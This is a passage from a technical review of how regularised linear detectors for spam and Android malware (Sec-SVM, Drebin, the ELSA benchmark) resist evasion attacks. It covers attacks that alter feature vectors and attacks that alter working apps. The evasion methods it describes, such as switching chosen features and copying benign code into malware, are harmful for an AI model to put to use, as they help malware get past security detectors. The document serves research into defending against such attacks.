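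The proof has two steps. First, an example's loss can rise by at most c‖w‖* times its share of the budget, so the total loss can rise by at most c‖w‖*, however the attacker divides the budget. Second, if at least one example is on the wrong side of the boundary, the attacker can reach that limit by using the whole budget on it, because its loss already rises by as much as its margin falls.

The second step needs training data that no hyperplane can separate. If a hyperplane can separate the data, some detectors misclassify no training examples, and the outside penalty may be larger than the loss the attacker can cause. For example, if detector A's only training example were the attack scoring 3.0, one whole switch could cause a loss of 0.4, but the outside penalty for that budget would be 2.4. The theorem also requires the permitted changes to be bounded and symmetric, so that the attacker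 can lower scores as much as raise them. It applies to examples of both classes.

Demontis and colleagues, who used this theorem in their work on sparsity, described its conditions as mild and easy to verify in practice. That description may not hold for detectors with very many features. Drebin's original dataset had about four times as many features as apps, and when there are more features than examples, a hyperplane can often separate the training data perfectly.

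### How much protection the shared budget gives

The equivalence may offer little guarantee against evasion, because the attack budget it covers can be tiny. If an SVM is trained by minimising ‖w‖∞ + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)), dividing the objective by C shows that the attacker's total budget is c = 1/C. With C = 0.01, that is 100 feature switches for the whole training set, or one for every hundred examples if there are 10,000. A spammer who edits every message makes far more changes than that.

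If each of m training examples had its own budget of c, instead of sharing one, the penalty could be as high as mc‖w‖*. Xu and colleagues called this overly conservative. Their objection is sound for random noise, which is very unlikely to push every example in its most harmful direction at once. They used it to explain why ordinary regularised classifiers often do better than classifiers built for per-example budgets when the disturbance is "noise-like and neutral". But in an evasion attack, every malicious input may contain the most harmful changes its author could make. The version with the penalty inside the loss therefore models evasion better, while the shared budget better explains why regularisation helps with ordinary variation in the data.

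### Matching the penalty to the attacker

Wherever the penalty goes, it contains the dual of the norm that measures the attacker's effort. Demontis and colleagues drew the practical conclusion:

- An L∞ penalty suits attackers who change a few features a lot, because it limits the most useful single change.
- An L2 penalty, as in the standard SVM, suits attackers who keep the ordinary length of the change small.
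- An L1 penalty suits attackers who shift many features by a small amount each, because it limits the sum of the small effects.

These pairings are slightly inexact for features that are either present or absent. An attacker who can make k switches can use each feature only once, so the score falls by at most the sum of the k largest absolute weights. This sum is also a norm, equal to the L∞ norm when k is 1 and the L1 norm when k covers every feature. With four switches, the totals are 6.4 for A, 3.2 for B and 6.7 for C, so B is still the safest, but its lead over A is smaller than when only the largest weights are compared. The case for an L∞ penalty gets weaker as the number of features an attacker can switch increases.

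Features also differ in how hard they are to change, and the penalty can reflect that. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, analysed a version of the L2 norm in which the same change can count for more in one feature than in another. Their results favour the dual of that norm as the penalty, and its advantage over the alternatives they tried grew as attacks became stronger. If one feature takes ten times as much effort to change as the others, this penalty counts its squared weight a hundredth as heavily, so the detector can rely more on that feature.

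Measuring the attacker's effort is harder than choosing the matching norm. Xu and colleagues suggested splitting the training data in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and using the direction and size of the differences to set the penalty. A defender who has collected successive versions of the same spam or malware could compare those instead, which would measure the changes attackers actually make.

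### The conflict between sparsity and security

Detector C needs only two stored weights, compared with ten for Detector B, and it is easy to see why it raised an alarm. Engineers who choose linear detectors because they are fast, small and easy to interpret therefore have good reason to prefer an L1 penalty. However, the penalty leaves the score dependent on a few features, which helps an attacker who switches whole features on or off.

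Demontis and colleagues proposed a compromise that they called the octagonal regulariser:

(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞

With ρ close to 0, training removes most features. Increasing ρ makes the weights more even but less sparse. ρ was chosen using a measure of evenness, the sum of the absolute weights divided by the product of the number of features, d, and the largest absolute weight. It is 1 when all weights have the same size and 1/d when only one is nonzero. B scores 1, A scores 0.33 and C scores 0.19, which matches how they rank against an attacker who switches whole features.

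The measure is less useful against additive attacks, as they acknowledged, because it counts weights that the attacker cannot exploit. Suppose an engineer keeps detector A's positive weights but gives each of features 6 to 10 a weight of −0.8. The attack still scores 3.0. An attacker who can only add features now needs four additions, as many as for B, even though the evenness measure is only 0.4. The large positive weights do not help this attacker, so the engineer has no need to penalise them.

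### Why smaller weights are not enough

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not move the decision boundary. Halving all of detector A's weights and its constant lowers the attack's score from 3.0 to 1.5 and the largest absolute weight from 2.4 to 1.2, but the smallest L1 change needed to reach the boundary is still 1.25. The weights of two detectors are therefore comparable only after adjusting for scale.

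A penalty can still help because the hinge loss fixes the scale. An example stops adding to the loss only when its margin reaches 1, so training has to find small weights that still give most examples a margin of about 1 or more. This usually means changing the weights relative to one another. If the penalty is so strong that the margins shrink as fast as the weights, evasion becomes no harder.

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) describes how, in linear models, adversarial training (training on worst-case examples) shifts the data relative to the loss, while weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, rescales the loss. The shift is the term ε‖w‖* in the formula above.

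*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) describes the effect of the L2 penalty as a rotation. The angle between the weight vector w and the line joining the average inputs of the two classes depends on the strength of the penalty. In earlier work on handwritten 3s and 7s, Tanay and Griffin had found that the regularisation level was key to controlling this tilt. They attributed one type of small change that evades detection to overfitting, which can tilt the boundary until it lies very close to the data.

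Suppose a feature hardly varies, but in the training sample its value is, by chance, 0.01 higher for malicious examples than for benign ones. With a weight of 200, that difference adds 2 points to the score, and an attacker can remove them by lowering the feature by 0.01. Even a weak penalty would shrink such a weight, and the detector would lose little because the difference was due to chance.

### Attackers change only malicious inputs

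In the theorem of Xu and colleagues, the attacker can alter training examples of both classes. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters only malicious inputs, such as spam, and does so after training. If the permitted changes are symmetric, restricting them to malicious inputs makes less difference than it might seem.

To train against an attacker who changes only malicious examples, the engineer adds ε‖w‖* inside the loss for those examples and leaves the loss for benign ones unchanged. Substituting b′ + ½ε‖w‖* for b moves half of this penalty to the benign examples, which gives the same objective as training against an attacker who changes both classes by ε/2. The two kinds of training therefore produce the same weights, and the detectors differ only in the constant b.

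The constant b makes no difference if the engineer later sets the threshold to flag a fixed share of benign inputs. Training on disguised attacks can therefore seem to improve detection when it has only raised b, which also increases false alarms. Any gain that remains at a fixed false-positive rate must come from the weights.

Asymmetric changes are a more serious problem for the theory. If attackers can add features but not remove them, their changes violate the symmetry condition, and the L∞ norm of all the weights is no longer the right penalty. With a total budget of ε, they can lower the score by at most ε times the size of the most negative weight. An L∞ penalty on all the weights still protects the detector, but it also shrinks positive weights, which these attackers can't exploit, and so may reduce accuracy without making evasion harder.

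A detector can also be trained to weight missed attacks and false alarms differently. Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016) reported in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* that combining this weighting with a regulariser suited to the attack can drastically improve a linear classifier's security.

The mathematical bound also applies only to the loss on altered copies of the training examples, so it does not directly cover malware that appears later. Xu and colleagues extended the argument by treating test examples as disturbed copies of training examples, and proved that the share of test examples left unmatched shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Their proof assumes that the training and test examples come from the same distribution, which is no longer true when attackers invent a new kind of attack.

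### The cost in accuracy

A linear detector is most robust when all its weights are zero. Altering a file then can't change its score, but the detector gives every input the same answer. A strong enough regularisation penalty produces this result. For linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, Ribeiro and colleagues calculated the exact attack budget above which predicting zero for every input minimises the worst-case error. This budget depends on the training data.

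Weaker penalties can also do harm. An L∞ penalty pushes the weights of strong and weak features towards equality, so the detector relies too little on useful features and too much on unreliable ones. Undisguised attacks may then score lower, which reduces the numerator of f(x)/‖w‖* as well as the denominator.

Vilucchio and colleagues separate these effects by splitting the error rate under attack into two parts. The standard error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right without an attack but that an attacker can make it get wrong. A detector with zero weights has no boundary error, so all of its error is standard error. A penalty is worth having if it reduces the boundary error by more than it increases the standard error.

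Goodfellow and colleagues found that an L1 penalty added to the training loss worked much worse than adversarial training for neural networks that read handwritten digits. The networks trained well on attacks that shifted every pixel by 0.25. With an L1 penalty on the first layer instead, even a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller than that shift, left the error rate above 5% on the training data. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to learn but brought no benefit. They argued that the penalty exaggerates the attacker's power even more in a deep network than in a linear model, so the result probably overstates the difficulty for linear detectors. They also warned that adversarial training worsens the fit of a model that is already too simple for its data.

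### When many detectors fit the training data

With enough features, many weight vectors classify every training example correctly. The training algorithm then partly determines which one is chosen. Researchers call this effect implicit bias because it acts like a penalty that isn't written into the training objective.

Ribeiro and colleagues found that, in linear regression with more features than examples, adversarial training gives the same solution for every budget below a certain threshold. That solution is the set of weights with the smallest dual norm among all those that fit the data exactly. Ordinary penalties approach it only as their strength goes to zero. The solution changes abruptly when the budget crosses the threshold, and above the threshold adversarial training can closely resemble ordinary regularisation. On records of 442 diabetes patients with 10 measurements each, training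 against L∞ attacks gave almost the same sequence of weights as an L1 penalty did. In some of their experiments, the best training budget differed from the budget of the attack that the model then faced.

In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) analysed training data that a hyperplane can separate even after the attacker's changes. They proved that adversarial training by gradient descent, the usual method, moves towards the direction of the weights with the smallest L2 norm that still classify every altered example correctly. Coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, moves towards the direction of those with the smallest L1 norm. The proof assumes infinitely small steps and unlimited training time.

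The result has an equivalent form that relates directly to penalties. The trained weights minimise

‖w‖ₐ + λ‖w‖*

among all those that give every unaltered training example a margin of at least 1. The first norm comes from the algorithm and the second from the attack, and λ grows with the attacker's budget. An engineer who uses gradient descent to prepare for attackers who switch a few features will therefore get weights that keep a mixture of the L2 and L∞ norms small, instead of the L∞ norm alone.

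In simulations with L∞ attacks, the choice of optimisation algorithm mattered much more for adversarial training than for ordinary training. With many relevant features and few training examples, gradient descent and coordinate descent performed about equally well when there was no attack. With adversarial training, the gap between training and test accuracy was more than 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent than for coordinate descent. The difference disappears at the largest attack budget that still leaves the data separable, because only one solution then remains.

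Expressing a linear detector's weights in terms of different variables can change which detector gradient descent finds. Tsilivis and colleagues replaced each weight with the difference of two squares, which allows exactly the same set of detectors. Gradient descent on the new variables then favoured a small L1 norm instead of a small L2 norm. Their proof does not rule out that training stops at a point that is not the true minimum.

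### Which penalty is best in theory

The best penalty depends on the data as well as the attack, so matching the penalty to the attack does not always give the best detector. Tsilivis and colleagues compared theoretical limits on the error rate under L∞ attacks, for which the matching penalty is L1. If only a few features matter and each input has many nonzero features, L1 is better than L2 with or without an attack. If many features matter but each input contains only a few of them, L2 is better, even under attack. The second case may apply to Drebin if a good detector needs many of its features rather than a handful.

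The best penalty also depends on the strength of the attack. Vilucchio and colleagues derived exact error rates for adversarial training with different penalties, in the limit where the numbers of features and examples both become very large. Against L∞ attacks, an L1 penalty did better than L2 when data were scarce and the attack was strong, almost entirely because it reduced the boundary error. With as many examples as features, the best penalty changed gradually from L2 to L1 as the attack became stronger, and a penalty between the two did best against moderate attacks. These calculations assume that the features are independent and normally distributed, which is very different from features that record the presence of strings, most of them absent. The direction of the trend is therefore more useful to a detector's designer than the exact crossover points.

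More recent papers also treat the attack budget and the ordinary penalty as separate settings. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) tunes them jointly. *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026), which tracks the weights step by step during training, notes that adversarial training is more sensitive than ordinary training to the learning rate, weight decay strength and when training stops. An engineer who adds an attack budget to an existing detector will therefore probably need to retune these settings.

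When the decision boundary is curved, no single norm of the weights measures the attacker's power. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on the more general result that adversarial training amounts to penalising a kind of length of the decision boundary. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) offers a practical method for one family of nonlinear classifiers. It uses the classifier's gradients to estimate the harmful changes during training, and reports that this makes the classifiers more robust.

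Most of this later theory covers L2 and L∞ attacks. Vilucchio and colleagues give exact formulas for Lp attacks, but not for p = 1, which describes a spammer or malware author who changes a few whole features. The argument for using an L∞ penalty against that attacker is based on the dual norm and on experiments with real detectors.

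## How well have regularised linear detectors held up in tests?

In tests on spam, PDF files and Android apps, attackers had to change more features to evade detectors with evenly spread weights than to evade a standard SVM. In a study of Drebin, they had to change about seven times as many. The number of changes needed was still small. In a 2025 benchmark, an attacker who could change 25 features of each app cut the detection rate of the most robust linear detector from 75% to 15%.

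### Early ways to even out the weights

Spam researchers began evening out feature weights before they had a theory of which penalty to use. *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* (Kolcz and Teo, 2009) was based on the intuition that if no single word counts for much, a spammer has to change many words to evade the filter.

Another heuristic, from about 2010, trains many linear classifiers and averages their scores. Each classifier is trained on a random sample of the examples and a random subset of the features. When the subset lacks a strong feature, the classifier has to rely on weaker features that carry similar information, so the averaged weights are more even than those of a single classifier. The average of linear scores is also linear, so the finished detector runs as fast as one classifier.

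Both methods make the weights more even, but neither explicitly limits the largest weight, so an engineer who uses them can't say in advance how far one change could lower the score.

### Five penalties on spam and PDF malware

In their work on sparsity, Demontis and colleagues compared five linear SVMs that differed only in their penalty. Three used the L1, L2 and L∞ norms respectively. The fourth used the elastic net, which mixes L1 with the squared L2 norm, and the fifth used the octagonal penalty, which mixes L1 with L∞.

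The emails came from TREC 2007, a public collection of about 75,000 messages, and the PDF collection held about 5,500 benign and 6,000 malicious files. From each collection, the researchers drew 500 benign and 500 malicious samples at random, trained on half and tested on the other half. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

The attacker knew every weight and could switch any of the 200 spam words on or off, or raise any of the 114 PDF keyword counts up to the highest value in the training data. Demontis and colleagues changed only the feature vectors and did not build altered emails or files. They measured performance by the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate, up to 10% false positives. This amounts to averaging the detection rate over that range, which is more lenient than measuring it at a fixed false-positive rate of 1%.

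On both spam and PDF files, the classifier trained with the L∞ penalty lost the least detection performance as the attacker changed more features. The dual-norm argument predicts this for an attacker who makes a few large changes. The classifier trained with the octagonal penalty was reasonably secure with far fewer nonzero weights.

The octagonal detector's loss of security depended on how the researchers tuned it. They chose each SVM's settings by cross-validation, which holds back part of the training data to compare settings. They scored each group of settings by adding two bonuses to its accuracy, one for evenly spread weights and one for weights of zero. The two bonuses were equal for PDF files, but for spam the bonus for evenly spread weights was twice as large.

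In the PDF tests, the octagonal SVM was harder to evade than the standard SVM, even though its weights were less even. The evenness measure can therefore mislead when an attacker can only add to a file.

Demontis and colleagues also altered an image of a handwritten 9 to make the detectors classify it as an 8. Detectors with L∞ and octagonal penalties resisted sparse changes better, while those with L2 and elastic net penalties resisted dense changes better. The comparison shows only one image, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

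Each test set had only about 250 malicious items, so at a detection rate of 50%, chance alone could move the result of one run by about 6 percentage points in either direction. At 1% false positives, the threshold would have depended on two or three benign files. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of penalty matters than it is of the exact gap between two similar penalties. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2016 paper on game-theoretic training, supports the same conclusion with a separate test on 1,000 word features from the same email collection. Two classifiers had more uniform weights than the standard SVM, and an attacker had to change more words to lower their scores significantly.

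### Sec-SVM and the Drebin study

Demontis and colleagues ran a much larger test on Drebin. Their detector, Sec-SVM (secure SVM), minimises the same objective as the standard SVM but keeps every weight between a lower and an upper limit. The limits have almost the same effect as an L∞ penalty, and they can differ between features if some are harder to change than others. In the experiments, all features shared one upper limit, chosen from 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and one lower limit, chosen from −0.1, −0.5 and −1.

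The researchers chose the limits that maximised the detection rate without attack plus one hundredth of the average detection rate under simulated attacks. Even a rise from 0% to 100% under attack could therefore offset a drop of only one percentage point in ordinary detection, so the procedure could never choose limits that lowered ordinary detection on the validation data by more than a point. This kept Sec-SVM accurate, but tighter limits might have made it harder to evade.

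The data consisted of 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. The researchers counted an app as malicious if at least five anti-virus scanners flagged it and as benign if none did. In each of ten runs, they drew 60,000 apps at random, trained the detectors on half and gave the other half to the attacker as surrogate data. The remaining apps, including about 3,000 malicious ones, formed the test set. The detectors used the 10,000 features whose frequencies differed most between malicious and benign training apps.

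The tests compared Sec-SVM with the standard SVM, an average of 50 linear SVMs, and a version of Sec-SVM that used only manifest features. Each of the 50 SVMs was trained on a random 80% of the examples and half of the features.

Without an attack, the averaged SVMs detected the most malware, more than 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. The standard SVM and Sec-SVM detected slightly less, so limiting the weights had little effect on detection. The manifest-only version did significantly worse, although its features are the hardest to remove from a working app.

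The researchers then tested five attackers, in order of increasing knowledge. The first sent unaltered malware, the second used DexGuard, the third used mimicry, the fourth trained a surrogate detector and the fifth knew the real weights. They tested the last three with additions alone and with additions plus removals from the code.

The fully informed attacker needed only two changes to lower the standard SVM's detection rate to 60%, but fifteen to do the same to Sec-SVM. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, but the ratio is 7.5. That ratio is imprecise because the standard SVM's count is so small. A count of three instead of two would reduce the ratio to five. The ratio also applies only to the fall to 60%, and could differ at another detection rate.

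Most of the difference comes from the weights. The largest absolute weight averaged about 2.5 for the standard SVM, 1 for the averaged SVMs and 0.5 for Sec-SVM, so a single change could lower Sec-SVM's score by only a fifth as much as the standard SVM's. The standard SVM also gave large weights to rare features. The attacker's most frequent change against it was adding a text-message call that only 2.4% of malware contained. That feature held 0.25% of the total absolute weight, 25 times an equal share among 10,000 features.

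Sec-SVM's weight limits also meant that the changes that worked best against it were the hardest to make. Tuning set a tighter limit on negative weights than on positive ones, so adding a benign feature lowered the score by less than removing a malicious one. Attacks on Sec-SVM therefore mostly removed features, while attacks on the other detectors mostly added them. Removing features can easily break an app, whereas adding them is usually safe.

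Sec-SVM's detection rate also fell more slowly than its rivals' when the attacker had only a surrogate. The test favoured this attacker, whose 30,000 surrogate apps matched the detector's training set in size and came from the same collection. Demontis and colleagues acknowledged, however, that Sec-SVM's results against the two best-informed attackers might be unsatisfying. They suggested retraining often and varying the sources of training data to make the detector harder to copy accurately.

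All these attacks changed only feature vectors, except DexGuard, which altered real apps. The researchers argued that a working app would be hard to alter in fifteen or more chosen ways, which would make Sec-SVM's advantage more valuable in practice, but they did not build such apps.

### Why close mimicry defeats any detector

For a given number of changes, the mimicry attack did less damage than attacks based on the weights. But with many changes, it produced malware whose features were very similar to those of benign apps. Demontis and colleagues concluded that no learning method could separate the two classes well in that case, and that designers need features that are harder to manipulate.

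A detector's score depends only on the feature vector, so a malicious app and a benign app with the same vector get the same score, whatever formula the detector uses. If an attacker could make the features of its malware follow exactly the same distribution as those of benign apps, a threshold that flags 1% of benign apps would also flag 1% of the malware.

A partial match between the distributions of malware and benign software also limits every detector. The detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If that distance is 0.2, a detector with 1% false positives can catch at most 21% of the malware. Regularisation can change how many features the attacker must alter to make the distributions this similar, but it can't raise the limit once they are.

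The experiment did not establish that mimicry comes this close, because Demontis and colleagues measured resemblance by the average share of features present in each of Drebin's eight feature sets. Two groups of apps can have the same averages but differ in which features occur together, and a nonlinear detector might pick up the difference.

### The ELSA benchmark

The Drebin study split one collection of apps at random, so the training and test apps came from the same period. A later benchmark tested the same kinds of linear detector on apps newer than the training data. The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), an EU project, ran it as a competition at a 2025 conference. *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, by Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, describes its purpose as comparing detectors in a realistic setting. Two of the four organisers, Demontis and Biggio, also helped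 design Sec-SVM.

Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) report the competition's results in *DeepTrust*. They have a stake in those results, because their own sequence of neural networks, also called DeepTrust, won the feature-vector track. The detectors trained on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, one in ten of them malicious. The test set for attacks had 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022, and entrants had to keep false positives at or below 1%.

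In the feature-vector track, the attacker knew the roughly 1.46 million Drebin features and could see the detector's score for each attempt, but did not know the weights. The attacker used a genetic algorithm that started from sets of features found in benign apps, kept the sets of changes that lowered the score most, and recombined and varied them. The attacker could add features of any type but remove only some types.

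The table shows the share of malware that each detector caught, by the number of features the attacker could change. SVM-CB is a linear SVM that limits the weights of features whose usefulness varies over time. For comparison, the table includes a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

| Detector | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
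| Drebin (standard SVM) | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.36% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 0.44% |
| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 0.82% |
| Random forest | 54.4% | 5.3% | 3.4% | 2.5% | 0.40% |
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 0.98% |

Sec-SVM also held up better than the standard SVM on newer apps. When the attacker made 25 changes, the standard SVM caught only 6 of the 1,250 malicious apps, while Sec-SVM caught 187. Without an attack, Sec-SVM again did slightly worse than the standard SVM, by about two percentage points. However, Sec-SVM had caught 942 apps before the attack, so 25 changes got four fifths of those past it.

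These figures probably overstate the linear detectors' robustness. Under the same rules, an attacker who knows a linear detector's weights can use the greedy method to calculate the best set of changes. That attack would succeed on every app where the genetic algorithm did, and perhaps on others, so Sec-SVM's detection rate against a fully informed attacker allowed 25 changes could have been at most 15%.

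The benchmark used newer apps and many more features than the Drebin study, and its detectors caught less malware even before the attack. The Drebin study's 60% after fifteen changes and the benchmark's 15% after 25 are therefore not points on a single curve.

DeepTrust's lead in the table is also not adjusted for its higher number of false alarms. It raised 49 on the 5,000 benign apps, compared with 22 for Sec-SVM and 18 for the standard SVM. Lowering the linear detectors' thresholds until they raised as many would have increased their detection rates, with and without an attack. It is hard to say by how much, but the gap between 15% and 43% is large.

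A second track altered the apps themselves rather than their feature vectors. The attacker could make up to 100 changes to an app, chosen from those a tool had already applied to it without errors. Sec-SVM then caught 11.7% of the malware, SVM-CB 4.9% and the standard SVM 3.8%. All three caught more than they did after 100 changes to feature vectors, and their order stayed the same. The order of other detectors changed. C-PCT, a neural network designed for repeated updating, caught 0.2% after 100 changes to feature vectors but 35.8% after 100 changes to apps. Tests on feature vectors can therefore give a misleading ranking of different types of detector.

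The third track had no attacker and measured how well detectors performed as apps changed between 2020 and 2022. It used the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most malware and most of its alarms are correct. Averaged over time, the standard SVM scored 0.793, DeepTrust 0.782 and Sec-SVM 0.771. Choosing a detector on this track alone would favour the standard SVM, which did worst of the linear entries in both other tracks.

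### Other recent tests

Linear detectors also do badly against attackers who shift many features slightly. Irawan and Atmajaya (2026), in *Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations*, tested two versions of logistic regression on about 100,000 apps, one with the elastic net and one with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of extreme examples. When the attacker could shift every feature by up to 0.10, F1 scores fell by 68% to 84%. The Huber version did 4% to 9% better than the elastic net against moderate attacks, and combining the two helped only marginally.

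The elastic net includes an L1 term, the penalty that matches L∞ attacks, so the result suggests that matching the penalty to the attack is not enough on its own. But the attacks changed only feature vectors, and a feature that records whether an app contains a string cannot shift by 0.10 in a real app. Irawan and Atmajaya also report that attacks in many small steps consistently did more damage than attacks in one large step. For a single linear detector, one full step in the right direction is the best L∞ attack, so this difference probably reflects how they set up the attacks.

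Neural detectors are not necessarily harder to evade. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) attacked eight neural detectors for Android malware, most with added defences, by changing their input feature vectors. Several let through more than 90% of attacks after fewer than ten changes. With no limit on the number of changes, the strongest detector had kept its accuracy above 83% against fifteen earlier attacks, but the new attack evaded it 94.6% of the time.

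The security of linear detectors can be measured more reliably than that of neural detectors. When the attacker knows the weights and can switch each feature independently, the greedy attack is optimal, so no stronger attack can overturn the Drebin study's result under those conditions. A neural detector may appear robust only because no one has found a better attack yet.

Several tests from 2026 altered working apps instead of assuming that attackers can change each feature independently. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) evaded seven Android detectors, including a linear SVM and Sec-SVM, with a mean success rate of 78.8%, although the attacker saw only whether the detector flagged each app. *DroidBreaker* (2026) also attacks Android detectors with working apps. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) compared linear, tree-based and neural detectors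 on 30 months of apps from Google Play, against attackers who could only add code from benign apps. Only the monotone detectors, whose scores cannot fall when an attacker adds a feature, were never evaded.

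## Can attackers make these changes in working software and real traffic?

Attackers can make these changes in working Android apps, though less reliably than early experiments suggested. There is less evidence for network traffic, where an attacker can easily alter some features but seldom finds out what the detector has flagged.

### Why a feature vector is not a program

A feature-space attack produces a list of numbers, which the attacker must still turn into a file. Drebin converts an app into a feature vector by a fixed procedure, but no procedure reliably does the reverse. Many apps can share one vector, and some vectors match no app. For example, Drebin infers which permissions an app uses from the system calls in its code, so no app can produce a vector that records a used permission but none of the calls that need it.

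Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints on attacks that must produce a real object:

- Available transformations are the changes the attacker has some way of making, such as adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved behaviour means that the altered object still does what the attacker wants. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers run a set of tests on both.
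- Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives any clean-up before classification, such as stripping out code that never runs.

*DroidBreaker* accepts the first two but disputes that the others are strict requirements. It argues that malware has to get past the detector, not fool an analyst, and that no machine-learning malware detector yet removes unused code, because such code is hard to find reliably. Which view is right depends on the defender. A phone that scans apps automatically has no analyst, but an app store may send doubtful files to its staff. An attack that relies on unused code could also stop working if defenders got better at removing it.

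Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits the constraints impose. A detector that withstands every permitted change to its feature vectors therefore withstands every real attack. But a successful feature-space attack guarantees a real one only if the attacker can set every feature independently, as with the pixels of an image. Feature-space tests also measure the attacker's work by the number of features changed, which is a poor measure because one piece of copied code can change twenty features at once.

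### Side-effect features

Adding one feature to an app often adds others. A system call may need valid parameters and supporting code, and each of these can contain strings that the detector counts. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended changes side-effect features. If δ is the change the attacker wants and η is the change that comes with it, a linear detector's new score is

f(x) + w·δ + w·η

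The last term can help the attacker or hurt.

*DroidBreaker* gives an example in which a change's side effect cancels its benefit. A malicious app has feature 2 and lacks features 1 and 3. Adding feature 1 lowers the score by 0.5. Hiding feature 2 would lower it more, because feature 2 has a larger weight, except that hiding it also introduces feature 3, whose positive weight cancels the whole reduction. An attacker who can make only one change therefore does better by adding feature 1.

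The greedy method described earlier still finds the fewest changes if the attacker ranks them by their total effect, including side effects, and no two changes affect the same feature. It can fail when changes share a feature. Suppose changes P and Q each remove 2 points from the score, but both also introduce the same unwanted feature, which adds 1.5. Either change alone lowers the score by 0.5, but together they lower it by 2.5 because the unwanted feature counts only once. If changes R and S each lower the score by 1 and the attacker needs to lower it by 2.4, the greedy method picks R, S and then P, although P and Q would have been enough.

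Side effects are also hard to predict. Pierazzi and colleagues considered it generally infeasible to calculate them exactly in advance for software. However, *DroidBreaker* reports that simple string matching can do this for Drebin's features if the changes are small and specific.

### Moving benign code into malware

Pierazzi and colleagues tested an attack that copies pieces of benign apps into malware. The copied code never runs, so it should add features that the detector associates with benign apps without changing the malware's behaviour. The attacker knew all the detector's weights. The data were about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, a tenth of them malicious, split at random into training and test sets.

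The attacks targeted only malware that the detectors had caught. The standard SVM had caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, and Sec-SVM, the version with capped weights from the 2017 Drebin study, had caught 4,108. Sec-SVM missed 31% of the malware before any attack, compared with 10% for the standard SVM. The two were not compared at the same false-positive rate, so part of that gap may come from the threshold.

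Every altered app evaded its detector. Most took less than 100 seconds to produce, and none took more than about 33 minutes. The attacker had to add more features to evade Sec-SVM, but the altered apps were similar in size and other statistics whichever detector they evaded. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that counting features had overestimated Sec-SVM's robustness.

The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the copying tool crashed. To check that the rest still worked, the researchers installed and started them on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. This "smoke test" can catch an app that fails to install or start, but not one that runs and no longer steals messages.

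### DroidBreaker and its re-test of earlier attacks

*DroidBreaker* used a stricter test. It ran the original and altered versions of each app on a real phone, simulated the same kind of user activity, and recorded crashes and security-relevant system calls. An altered app failed if it crashed or did not make a call seen in the original run. Each pair ran for four minutes, so the test could miss behaviour that starts later.

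Their own attack changes individual components of an app instead of copying large blocks of code. They tried it on 100 malware apps that the detectors had caught, excluding apps whose code was packed to prevent analysis. With access to the detectors' weights, it evaded both linear detectors every time, changing an average of 1.0 features for the standard SVM and 6.2 for Sec-SVM. Of 50 altered apps tested in full, 46 kept their behaviour. Two of the other four broke even when the researchers unpacked and rebuilt the original apps unchanged, and the monitoring tool could not fully trace the remaining two.

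The researchers then re-ran three attacks: that of Pierazzi and colleagues, ADE (Li and Li, 2020), and the query-based AdvDroidZero (He and colleagues, 2023). ADE produced no working files from the researchers' apps, so they tested altered apps that Li and Li had released.

| Attack | Apps built | Ran without errors | Kept their behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
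| Pierazzi and colleagues, as released | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The same after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 or 38 of 50 |
| ADE, apps released by its authors | not tested | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

The second row is for the standard SVM. Against Sec-SVM, the released code built no apps. For the twice-repaired version, *DroidBreaker* reports 32 working apps in its table but 38 in its text, and the rest of the paper doesn't show which is right. Both figures are well below a 100% success rate.

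Earlier papers had therefore counted many broken apps as successes, or had not checked. The re-test doesn't prove that Pierazzi and colleagues' apps never ran. Their tool depends heavily on the versions of the software around it, so a later setup may have broken it. The eight researchers who wrote *DroidBreaker* also had an interest in showing that rival attacks fail, but they had less reason to exaggerate the weakness of Sec-SVM, since four of them had helped design it.

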